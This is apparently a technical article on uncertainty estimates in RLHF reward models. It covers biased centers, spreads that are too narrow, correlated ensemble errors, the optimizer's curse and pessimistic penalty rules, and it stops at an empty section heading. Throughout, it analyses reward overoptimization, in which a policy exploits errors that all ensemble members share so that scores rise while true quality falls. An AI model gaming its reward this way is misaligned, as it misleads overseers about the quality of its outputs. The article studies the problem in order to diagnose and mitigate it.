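# Biased centers and too-narrow spread in reward-model uncertainty under distribution shift

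## Reward models, optimization, and the two ways an uncertainty estimate can fail

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person (or sometimes another model) picked the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use the scores to train the language model to give responses that people would pick. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

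Developers want to estimate the true reward r*, which is the actual quality of a response. Nobody observes r* directly, and the score can be wrong, so some reward models give both a point estimate m (the center) and a standard deviation s around it (the spread) for each response. An optimizer can then discount a high score when the spread is large. This safeguard fails when the center is systematically off, or when the center is right on average but the spread understates how much it varies.

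*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) presents learned reward models as the tool for qualities with no single correct answer, such as tone, politeness and harmlessness. It treats reinforcement learning from automatically checkable rewards as an extension alongside them. Checkable rewards need a rule that a program can apply, as in mathematics and coding. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that most tasks have no such rule.

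### From comparisons to scores

The usual training recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers response y to response y′ for the prompt x:

P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training maximizes the probability of the choices in the data by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ is the rejected one. The network is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer has been replaced with a head that outputs a single number.

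Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. A user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and suggesting a check of a recent source. The rater prefers the second answer, but the label records only that choice, not the reason for it. The second answer is more up to date, longer and more hedged, so from this comparison alone a reward model could learn to reward up-to-date information, length or hedging.

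### Optimizing against the score

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use a reward model. The language model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. No weights change, yet the responses that come out follow a different distribution from the ones the model would give unaided. Researchers measure the difference by the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the old probability of a response. For best-of-n they usually quote

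KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

which comes to about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). A good part of the literature has treated this as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. They consider a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However large n gets, best-of-n can do no more than return the better output every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every single response has a probability of at most δ and n²δ is far below 1, so that the same response hardly ever turns up twice among the n. Long free-form answers plausibly meet that condition for moderate n. One-word answers don't.

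Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In this setting the model is called the policy, π, and training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and λ sets the price of moving away from it. The most common algorithm for the job is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The exact optimum has a simple form: it multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/λ) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Scoring errors therefore enter exponentially. With λ = 0.5, a response that the reward model overrates by two points gets e⁴, or roughly 55, times the weight it would get with a correct score.

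Both methods shift the distribution of responses that the reward model has to judge, even if the prompts stay the same. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained reward models on 46,000 prompts with two responses each and ran best-of-n with n as high as 12,500. At that n, the winning response is, on average, in around the top 1/12,500 of all responses to its prompt by score. We would expect only about seven of the 92,000 training responses to rank that high for their own prompts. The optimizer therefore keeps selecting responses from a region where the reward model has almost no data, even though every candidate came from ordinary sampling.

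Reinforcement learning can go further, since each update starts from the last policy and can reach text that the original model would practically never write. The KL term limits how far the policy moves but does not correct the reward model's scores along the way. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) notes that the term offers no particular protection when the compared responses came from a different model. This situation is common. In the paper's dialogue data, a model with 52 billion parameters had written the responses, while the policy being trained was PaLM 2-XXS.

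Selecting responses by score leads to overestimated rewards even when the text is familiar to the reward model. Suppose the score equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise accounts for a quarter of the variance of the scores. A response that scores four points above the mean then has an expected true reward only three points above the mean. The remaining point is noise, and this overestimate grows as selection becomes stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) work through this case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and observe that, under these assumptions, the true reward still rises with the score, but more slowly. If the true reward starts to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern. They might have heavier tails, for example, or grow as the responses become more unusual.

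### Overoptimization and the gold reward model

Overoptimization is optimization that keeps raising the reward model's score while the true reward stalls or falls. Measuring it requires the true reward, and human ratings are too expensive to collect at every step of a long run. Gao and colleagues instead ran a simulation in which the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model served as the true reward. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one with the higher gold score. The researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and used the rest to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked both scores as the policy moved away from its starting point. The gold score rose at first and then declined.

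Other studies have used the same design with different labels or models. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels because human raters agree with each other only about 60 to 75% of the time. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and related the attainable gain to the number of comparisons as well as to the KL budget.

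Researchers can compute the error of the center exactly in this design because r* is known for every response. But the experiment simply defines the gold score as the true reward. If the gold model learned a bias toward long answers from human raters, a proxy that copies the bias counts as accurate. Gold-reward experiments can therefore reveal errors that come from too little data, noisy labels or a proxy that is too small, but not errors in what the labels reward.

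### Where the center and the spread come from

An ensemble is the most common source of a spread. One trains K reward models, the members, and has each of them score the response. The center is their mean and the spread their standard deviation:

m = (r₁ + … + r_K) / K, s = √( Σ (r_k − m)² / (K − 1) ).

An ensemble's uncertainty estimate depends on what differs between its members. Coste and colleagues trained all five members on the same data with the same settings and varied only the random seed, which determines the scoring head's initial weights and the order of the data. Eisenstein and colleagues also built ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. To save compute, some people train several small heads on top of one frozen language model, so all members use the same internal representation of the response.

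Monte Carlo dropout uses a single network. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units, normally only during training. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on during scoring and scores the same input K times, drawing a new random subset each time. The mean and standard deviation of the K scores serve as the center and spread.

Bayesian statistics starts from a probability distribution over the weights (the prior) and updates it on the data to get the posterior. A Laplace posterior approximates the result with a bell curve around the most probable weights. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, evaluates a version in which a frozen language model turns the prompt and response into a vector of features z, and the reward is a weighted sum θᵀz. The center m is θᵀz at the most probable weights, and the spread is s = √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H adds up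 the feature differences between the preferred and the rejected response over all training pairs, plus a term from the prior. The spread is large if the response has features on which the training pairs seldom differed.

We can learn little about the center from this spread. If we swap the winner and the loser in every training pair, the weights change sign and the center ranks all responses in reverse order. H stays the same because each difference enters it as a product with itself, so the spread stays the same too. A small spread from this method means that the data covered the relevant features, but it doesn't show whether the labels were correct.

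All three methods aim at epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and shrinks with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself. If half of all raters like a breezy tone and half dislike it, no amount of data will predict the next rater's choice. In the Bradley-Terry setting the division is neat: the coin-flip probability σ(…) carries all the aleatoric uncertainty and the reward behind it is a fixed function, so any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. (Some reward models break with this and predict a noise level for each response as well.)

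Members of an ensemble can give a response very different scores even when they agree on how much better it is than another. The Bradley-Terry formula contains only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding any constant C(x) to all scores for the prompt x doesn't change the fit to the data. Each member may therefore end up with a different constant. Suppose three members score response A at 2, 7 and −3, and response B at 1, 6 and −4. All three score A exactly one point above B, but the sample standard deviation of A's scores is 5, entirely because the members have different constants.

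For a single reward model, the per-prompt constant is harmless because it cancels when comparing responses to the same prompt. In an ensemble, it makes the spread, minimum and median of the scores unreliable. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² during training, which pulls the average score of each pair toward zero. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty for its ensembles and describes the step as crucial and often overlooked. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that per-prompt offsets remain even after every member is put on a common overall scale, and that they keep inflating the disagreement. The Laplace method has a similar problem. A feature that never differs within a pair cancels out of H, so only the prior constrains its weight, and the feature adds to the spread without affecting any choice between responses.

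### The two failures, for one response

Take one prompt and one response, with scores properly centered. Imagine that the developers repeat the entire training procedure many times, each time with a fresh sample of comparisons and fresh random seeds, and write down the center. The centers will scatter around some average. The distance from that average to the true reward is the center bias,

b = E[m] − r*,

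and the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(m − r*)²] = b² + Var(m).

If the true reward is 1.0 and the centers average 2.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, then the bias b is 1.2. The expected squared error is 1.44 + 0.25 = 1.69, and the typical error is its square root, 1.3.

Suppose the model's reported spread is 0.5, which is exactly how much the center varies between training runs. That spread is still little help, because the true reward lies more than two spreads below the average center. If the reported spread were 0.2, the estimate would have both failures. If b were zero and the reported spread were 0.2, only the spread would be wrong. Any single center could easily be off by 0.5, but retraining and averaging the centers would fix that error, though this would not remove a nonzero b.

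Whether the model with a spread of 0.5 is "underdispersed" depends on what the spread should match. A spread of 0.5 is adequate if it should match the variation of the center, √Var(m), but far too small if it should match the total error, which is 1.3 here. The second standard is common. For classifiers, *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) requires the variance a model reports to equal the expected squared error of individual predictions drawn from the model. That error is the variance plus the squared distance between the average prediction and the truth, so the condition fails whenever the average is off. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a robotics paper, divides error by spread. Five separately trained models did about twice as well on that ratio as five heads on one shared network, though on only four test trajectories, and we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the errors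 shrank or the spread grew.

Under the second usage, every center bias is also an underdispersion, so it is meaningless to ask which of the two failures drives overoptimization. From here on, underdispersion means a spread below √Var(m), and we note where a source measures spread against total error instead.

Ensembles complicate this definition. An ensemble's spread measures how much single members vary. If their errors were independent, the mean would vary less than any one member, and the spread would overstate the mean's variation. But the members of a seed-only ensemble all train on the same comparisons, so they share errors caused by the quirks of that sample. These errors would change with a fresh sample, so they belong to Var(m) and not to b, but they don't appear as disagreement between members. The error that members share is therefore a mixture of center bias and variation that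 the spread misses.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, demonstrate both failures on a toy problem, fitting a one-dimensional curve. They trained networks on 20 fresh datasets with 10 seeds each to measure how much the predictions vary, and compared this with an ordinary ensemble of ten networks trained on one dataset. The ensemble's spread was too small because it included variation from the seeds but not from the data. The usual remedy, resampling the data for each member, still gave too small a spread in their tests. Where the curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, all the networks missed it in the same way, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low and the error was counted as noise instead. Fitting this curve is much simpler than training a language model, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

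The center bias b also depends on what is held fixed when the procedure is repeated. If every repetition starts from the same pretrained model, that model's quirks recur each time and count as bias. If pretraining also varies, some of those quirks become variance instead. A bias that all raters share stays in b in both cases.

A Bayesian may object to the whole distinction, on the grounds that b is just uncertainty left out of the model. If raters might overvalue length, the model should include an unknown effect of length on the ratings, with a prior wide enough to cover the plausible sizes. The comparisons cannot separate that effect from real quality, so the posterior stays wide and the shared error appears as spread.

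This is right in principle, and it explains why neither failure is a fixed property of the data. In practice, the prior has to be wide in the right place. With the Laplace method above, a wider prior on the weights increases the spread mainly for features that rarely varied in the comparisons. Length varied often, so the posterior for its weight will be narrow, and if the raters were misled, it will be centered on the wrong value. Only an explicit term for the raters' error helps, and someone has to anticipate that error to include it. For large Bayesian networks, Jiménez and colleagues call the choice of prior "quite arbitrary", and they count priors among the causes of bias because a prior pulls the estimate toward values that the data did not suggest. Even a perfect prior of this kind would give a wide spread around a center that may still be too high, and the spread would help only if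 the optimizer used it.

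## Theory: why agreement between models cannot rule out a shared error

When five reward models give a response nearly the same score, the scores may all be close to the true reward, or they may all be wrong in the same way. Afrin and Shihab calculate how much of an ensemble's error appears as disagreement between the models and how much remains in the ensemble's center. They then bound the damage an optimizer can do by exploiting the error in the center.

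### Shared and member-specific error

Write J for the number of members. The score that member j gives to the response y has three parts:

r_j(x, y) = r*(x, y) + o_j(x) + e_j(x, y).

The offset o_j(x) is the same for every response to prompt x. It combines the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry training does not determine and member j's average error over the language model's responses. The remainder e_j therefore averages zero over those responses. The calculation below assumes that all members have the same offset.

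For one response, let ē be the average of the J errors. Expanding the squares gives

(1/J) Σ e_j² = ē² + (1/J) Σ (e_j − ē)².

The left side is the members' average squared error. The first term on the right is the squared error of the center, and the second is the disagreement, which is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. The true reward and any error that all members make equally drop out of the disagreement because they are the same for every member.

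Now average over responses. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ, then the variance of their sum consists of J terms σ² and J(J − 1) terms ρσ². Dividing by J² gives the error variance of the center,

Var(ē) = σ² (1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J),

and the disagreement gets the rest,

σ² − Var(ē) = σ² (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

Unlike Var(m), both quantities describe how the errors of one trained ensemble vary from response to response.

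With J = 5, σ = 1 and ρ = 0.65, the center's error variance is 0.72, compared with 1 for a single member, and only the remaining 0.28 appears as disagreement between members. About 1.4 members with independent errors would give the same variance of 0.72, so that is the ensemble's effective size. In general, the effective size is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), which stays below 1/ρ however many members the developers add.

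| Members J | Correlation ρ | Error variance of the center | Disagreement | Effective members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.65 is realistic, because Afrin and Shihab fitted about that value to a pair of real reward models, and their panels of four models from three families had about 1.5 effective members. Among the five-member ensembles in the table, the one whose members disagree most has by far the most accurate center. A developer who chose the ensemble with the least disagreement would get the least accurate center of the three.

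The reported spread s divides by J − 1 instead of J, so s² averages σ²(1 − ρ). In the worked case that is 0.35, which makes the spread about 0.59, while the center's typical error is about 0.85. Measured against total error in this way, the spread of a five-member ensemble is too small whenever ρ exceeds 4/9, and too large whenever ρ is lower. (For J members the threshold is (J − 1)/(2J − 1).)

Each member's error can be written as e_j = c + u_j, where c is the shared error and u_j is independent for each member. Then c has variance ρσ², each u_j has variance (1 − ρ)σ², and the center's error is c plus the average of the u_j. For any one response, c is a number, and it exactly equals the response's center bias b if it recurs whenever the developers repeat the training. Errors caused by quirks of a shared training sample do not recur in this way.

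### The identification limit

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the scores can recover c. Take any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses to each prompt. Suppose the true reward were r* + h instead of r*, and every member's error were e_j − h instead of e_j. The errors would still average zero. Each score is the sum of the true reward, the offset and the error, so h cancels and every member gives every response the same score as before. Any statistic computed from the scores is therefore the same in both cases, although the center's error differs by h.

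For example, suppose the language model gives responses A and B equally often, and three members score A at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and B at 0.1, 0.0 and −0.1. The spread is 0.1 for both responses, whatever the true rewards are. If the true rewards are 2 for A and 0 for B, all three members are nearly right. If they are 0.5 and 1.5, every member overrates A by about 1.5 points, underrates B by about as much, and prefers the worse response.

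The proof requires h to average zero only because any constant part of h would belong to the offset, which doesn't affect the choice of response. The proof holds for any number of ensemble members, however different they are, and applies equally to scores from Monte Carlo dropout or a Bayesian posterior. New human comparisons would expose some shared errors, but not those that the raters also make. For those, developers need either an anchor (a measurement of quality from outside the ensemble) or an assumption that rules out most choices of h.

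One such assumption is a model of how the scores arise. Afrin and Shihab point to CARE, a 2026 method by Zhao and colleagues that separates quality from shared influences on the scores without any correct labels, if that model is right. Calibration is another candidate, with evidence from image classifiers. Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on the ImageNet photographs, each with its own initial weights and a resampled training set, and computed the squared bias and the variance for every test image. On correctly classified images the two were nearly equal, and a straight line relating their logarithms explained 98% of the variation, so disagreement between the networks was a good guide to their bias on those images.

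Chen and colleagues prove that the networks' average error rate approximately equals the rate at which two of them disagree, if the ensemble is well calibrated. To see why, consider the images that 70% of the networks confidently label "cat" and 30% confidently label "dog". If the ensemble is calibrated, 70% of these images show cats and 30% show dogs. A randomly chosen network is then wrong on 42% of them, which is also how often two randomly chosen networks disagree.

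To say that the models are calibrated is to make a claim about the truth, which is the information that the scores lack. A reward model would also have to be calibrated on the responses that the optimizer selects, which is hard to justify from a test on ordinary responses. On the images that the networks misclassified, the squared bias was larger than the variance, and an optimizer that searches for overrated responses is looking for cases of that kind.

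### What selection does to the error

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision analysis in which an analyst makes noisy estimates of the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the estimate for the recommended option is too high on average.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The proof starts with the chosen option's estimate minus its true value. The truly best option is worth at least as much as the chosen one, so substituting its true value cannot increase the difference. Its estimate is no higher than the chosen option's, so substituting that estimate cannot increase the difference either. The result is the truly best option's estimation error, which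 averages zero, so the original difference averages zero or more.

If the options are equally good and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.54 with ten, and about 1.77 with 16.

If 16 responses are equally good and each center has an independent error that averages zero, best-of-16 will still return a response whose score is 1.77 standard deviations too high on average. Someone who compares the winners' scores with their true quality over many prompts will find a consistent overstatement and could easily mistake it for center bias, even though the center bias b of every response is zero.

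Developers can distinguish center bias from the overstatement caused by selection by training a new ensemble on fresh comparisons and using it to rescore the same winners. The overstatement from selection disappears on average, because the new ensemble's errors did not affect which winners were chosen, but center bias remains.

Real differences in quality weaken the effect. When the true values of three options lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper printed 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.) When the true values lie three standard deviations apart, the overestimate falls to 0.07.

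Correlation between the errors of different options also weakens the effect. Smith and Winkler take two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst then picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always coincide, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the overstatement averages zero. Similarly, a reward-model error that affects all candidates for a prompt equally does not contribute to the effect. The ρ in the ensemble formula instead measures correlation between members' errors on the same response. This correlation strengthens the effect because it leaves more error in the center, and that error still differs between candidates.

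Afrin and Shihab put a bound on the overstatement. They assume that the center's error on each candidate has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. Take n candidates with errors ē₁, …, ēₙ and any t > 0. The exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of e^(tē) over all candidates, and under the assumption each term of that sum averages at most e^(t²v/2). Because the exponential function is convex, it follows that

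E[max ē] ≤ (log n)/t + tv/2.

The right side is smallest at t = √(2 log n / v), where it equals √(2v log n). The winner's expected overstatement is therefore at most the average offset plus √(2v log n). Picking the winner by score instead of by true reward lowers the expected true reward by at most 2√(2v log n), and the offset cancels in this bound.

The bound grows slowly with the number of candidates n, rising by only 41% when n goes from 16 to 256 and log n doubles. Adding members does little to lower it when their errors are correlated. For the five-member ensemble with ρ = 0.65 and 16 equally good responses, the bound is 2.0 and the expected overstatement with normal errors is 1.77 × √0.72, or 1.50. Each component of the error contributes in proportion to its variance, so about 1.35 of the 1.50 comes from the shared error and 0.15 from the member-specific errors. With infinitely many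 such members, the expected overstatement would still be 1.42.

The assumption about the tails matters a great deal. Suppose one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that every member overrates by ten points, and all members score everything else correctly. The error variance is then about 0.1, and using that figure for v would give an expected overstatement of at most 1.2 points at n = 1,000. But best-of-1,000 has a 63% chance of drawing the phrase at least once, and if the responses are otherwise equally good, it will then return one that contains the phrase. The average overstatement is therefore 6.3 points, even though the members never disagree.

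Reinforcement learning can also violate the assumptions behind this result. Afrin and Shihab extend the bound to searches that use earlier scores to propose new candidates, but only if the error still averages zero, with thin tails, given everything that happened earlier in the search. A policy that has shifted toward overrated responses no longer meets this condition, because its typical response has a positive shared error even before any further selection.

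### Ensembles of unbiased reward models

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It considers the policy that exactly optimizes the reinforcement learning objective at a given λ when the reward is the mean of J reward models. These models are independent draws from one distribution, such as separate runs of the same training procedure. Let r̄ be the average reward model over infinitely many runs. As J grows, the true reward of the optimized policy approaches that of a policy optimized for r̄, and the expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. If r̄ equals the true reward r*, ensembling therefore approaches the result of optimizing r* directly, which gives the highest true reward any policy can achieve at the same KL divergence.

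The proof has two steps. First, if two reward functions are close on the reference policy's responses, optimizing either one gives a similar true reward. The gap in true reward is at most a constant times the standard deviation of r* times the root-mean-square difference between the two functions. Second, the mean of J unbiased members approaches r* as J grows. Squaring the average of their errors gives J² products. The J(J − 1) products that multiply the errors of two different members average to zero, because the errors are independent and each averages zero. That leaves the J squared errors, so the mean squared error is σ²/J.

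This is the ensemble formula with ρ = 0. If the errors are correlated, the products of different members' errors don't average out, and the mean squared error never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.65, even an infinitely large ensemble has 81% of a single member's root-mean-square error.

The theorem's terms lead to the same conclusion. Given the comparisons, the members of a seed-only ensemble are independent draws, but r̄ is then the average over seeds for that one dataset, including its quirks. The ensemble still converges, but to the policy for the wrong reward. For independent members, r̄ − r* equals the center bias b. Monteiro Paes and colleagues offer this explanation for the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in their ensembles.

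The 1/√J rate is also little help in working out how many members would be enough. The constant can be as large as e^(2B/λ)/λ, where B is the largest absolute reward. For rewards between −2 and 2 and λ = 0.5, that is about 6,000. If σ and the standard deviation of r* are both 1, the gap is guaranteed to fall below one point only at around 36 million members. Real ensembles may well converge much faster than this worst case, but the paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

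Bradley-Terry training does not force r̄ to equal r*, even with unlimited data and careful raters. In an example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the responses to a prompt fall into two groups, such as direct answers and answers with step-by-step reasoning, and raters only compare responses within a group. Adding M points to every response in one group and subtracting M from every response in the other leaves all the score differences in the data unchanged. The model therefore fits exactly as well as before, but every response's score is now off by M points. Unlike a per-prompt constant, this shift can change which response wins.

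Whether an ensemble would reveal such a gap in the data depends on what determines M in practice. If M comes from the random initial weights of the scoring head, the members will differ and the spread will be large, but if it comes from the pretrained model that all members share, they will agree on an arbitrary value.

### Posteriors that narrow around a wrong value

Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy for the optimizer's curse. The analyst puts a prior on the true values and picks the option with the highest posterior mean. That mean already takes all the estimates into account, including that this option ranked highest, so selection adds no further overstatement. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get the probabilities in practice.

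Disagreement between ensemble members is a poor basis for estimating the variance of the center's errors. Suppose that true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, that true rewards have variance 1, and that the center's errors have variance 0.72, as in the five-member ensemble above. A response whose center is four points above the average then has an expected true reward 4/1.72, or 2.3, points above it. A developer who estimates the error variance from disagreement, as if the members' errors were independent, gets 0.35/5 = 0.07 and expects 3.7 points. Shrinking the center toward the average is a sound method, but with this variance it removes only about 0.3 of the 1.7 points of overstatement.

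A full posterior over the weights of a reward model can fail in the same way. If its model of how the data arise is wrong, more data concentrate the posterior on the weights that best predict the data, whether or not those weights give the true reward. Suppose that a confident tone adds nothing to the quality of an answer, but that raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time. With a wide prior and no term for the raters' error, the posterior for the weight of tone centers on log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41, and its standard deviation after N comparisons is roughly 1/√(0.24N).

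After 100 comparisons the spread is 0.20, and the true value of zero lies two spreads from the center. After 10,000 comparisons the spread is 0.02, and the true value lies 20 spreads away. The posterior's spread is not too narrow, since a fresh sample of 10,000 comparisons would move the estimate by only about 0.02. The error is entirely in the center, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind makes the wrong value look more certain.

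Misspecification can also make the spread too small. Suppose the 10,000 comparisons come from 50 raters whose personal weights for tone have a standard deviation of 0.5. A new group of 50 raters would shift the average by about 0.5/√50, or 0.07, but a model that treats all 10,000 choices as independent would still give a spread of 0.02. Recruiting more raters or modeling a separate weight for each rater would help here, but neither would correct for a preference for confident answers that all raters share.

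The spread of a neural network ensemble can likewise be independent of the training labels, at least in a simplified setting. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald, 2022) studies networks that are trained to minimize squared error and differ only in their random initial weights. For infinitely wide networks, the ensemble mean is a weighted sum of the training labels, but the formula for the variance contains only the inputs. Changing the labels, even to systematically wrong ones, therefore moves the mean and leaves the spread unchanged. In networks of finite width, the labels do affect the variance, through terms that shrink in proportion to one over the width. The formulas don't carry over directly to reward models, which learn from comparisons and usually start from a pretrained network.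 However, swapping winners and losers also leaves the Laplace spread for reward models unchanged.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that this gap is common to ensembles, Bayesian networks and related methods. These methods represent uncertainty as a distribution over predictors, whose width can describe only variance. They can't measure bias because it is a distance from the truth, which they have no access to. Making the network large enough to represent the truth exactly doesn't solve the problem, because bias also comes from finite data and from the regularization needed to learn from it.

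In the regression example, the bias appeared in the noise estimate. A Bradley-Terry reward model has no separate noise estimate, but a similar bias can occur. If raters follow a consistent rule that the network fails to learn, the best fit is a small score difference, which implies that the raters chose almost at random.

Jiménez and colleagues recommend assessing bias separately, with held-out data or expert knowledge, and treating reported epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound on the uncertainty that better data or models could remove. The second recommendation doesn't always hold for the center of an ensemble. If the errors of five members have a correlation well below 4/9, the members' spread is larger than the center's typical error, so it isn't a lower bound on that error. Developers can't calculate that correlation from the scores, because an unknown shared error would change it.

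## Theory: what an uncertainty penalty can and cannot correct

An optimizer needs a single number for each response, so developers must combine the center and the spread. The table shows four ways to do this for a response that five ensemble members score at 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9 and 0.3. The center is 1.7 and the spread is 0.79.

| Rule | Formula | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | m | 1.70 |
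| Minimum | lowest r_j | 0.30 |
| Mean minus k standard deviations | m − k·s | 0.91 at k = 1 |
| Mean minus w times the variance | m − w·s² | 1.39 at w = 0.5 |

Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and the variance rule. One ensemble member that badly overrates a response can pull up the mean, but the minimum is safe as long as at least one member does not overrate the response. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) uses a lower confidence bound for best-of-n, which is the standard-deviation rule.

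The weight k does not depend on the scale of the rewards, but w does. Doubling every score doubles m and s but quadruples s², so developers must halve w to keep the same ranking.

Taking the minimum of the ensemble members' estimates involves no penalty weight to tune, but adding members increases the penalty, as raising a weight would. If the estimates are normally distributed, their minimum lies below the mean by an average of about 1.2 standard deviations for five members and 3.0 for 500. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) applies the formula behind these figures to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without new trials. An and colleagues needed 500 members for stable learning on one simulated robot task.

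### One formula behind the rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the mean, the minimum and the variance rule from one expression. They treat the reward of a response as a random quantity r with distribution p, which could simply give each member's score equal weight. They then imagine an adversary who may replace p with a less favorable distribution Q, but pays β for every nat of KL divergence between the two. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

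r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To find the minimum, let Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)] and let Q\*(r) = p(r) · e^(−r/β) / Z, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Writing out the logarithms shows that every Q satisfies

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = −β log Z + β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*).

The last term is never negative and equals zero when Q = Q\*, so

r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)],

with the expectation taken under p.

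If β is very large, the adversary barely changes the members' weights, and r̃ is close to the mean. If β is close to zero, the adversary puts nearly all the probability on the worst member. For J equally weighted members, r̃ lies between the lowest score and the lowest score plus β log J, so it approaches the lowest score as β shrinks to zero.

For a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, completing the square in the exponent gives

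−r/β − (r − m)²/(2s²) = −(r − m + s²/β)²/(2s²) − m/β + s²/(2β²).

The squared term on the right has the shape of a normal distribution centered on m − s²/β, and it integrates to the usual constant. That leaves E[e^(−r/β)] = e^(−m/β + s²/(2β²)), and therefore

r̃ = m − s²/(2β).

This is the variance rule with w = 1/(2β). The adversary lowers the mean reward by s²/β and incurs a penalty of half that amount.

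For the five scores in the table, the exact formula gives 1.38 at β = 1 and the normal approximation gives 1.39. At β = 0.1 the exact formula gives 0.46, but the approximation gives −1.43, far below any member's score. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles. Five scores determine the variance only to within about 71%, and finer features of the distribution even less precisely.

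By default, Hahami and colleagues set β equal to the coefficient on KL divergence in the policy's training objective (λ in the notation above). This leaves one fewer parameter to tune, though they note that the two parameters serve different purposes and need not be equal.

The uncertainty penalty comes from the decision to guard against a worst case, not from probability theory alone. Hahami and colleagues also take a Bayesian approach, which treats a high reward as evidence that a response is optimal and averages over the uncertainty. This gives a score of β log E[e^(r/β)], which equals m + s²/(2β) when the reward is normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, so uncertainty raises the score.

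Hahami and colleagues do not derive the standard-deviation rule, but it follows if the adversary has a fixed budget instead of a price. Let the adversary choose any Q within ρ nats of p. The worst mean reward is then a quantity known as the entropic value-at-risk. *RASR* (2022), a paper on risk-averse planning, defines it in a form equivalent to the largest value of r̃ − βρ over all β. For a normal distribution this means maximizing m − s²/(2β) − βρ. The best β is s/√(2ρ), and the result is

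m − s√(2ρ).

A budget of half a nat therefore corresponds to k = 1, and a budget of two nats to k = 2.

### What happens to a center bias

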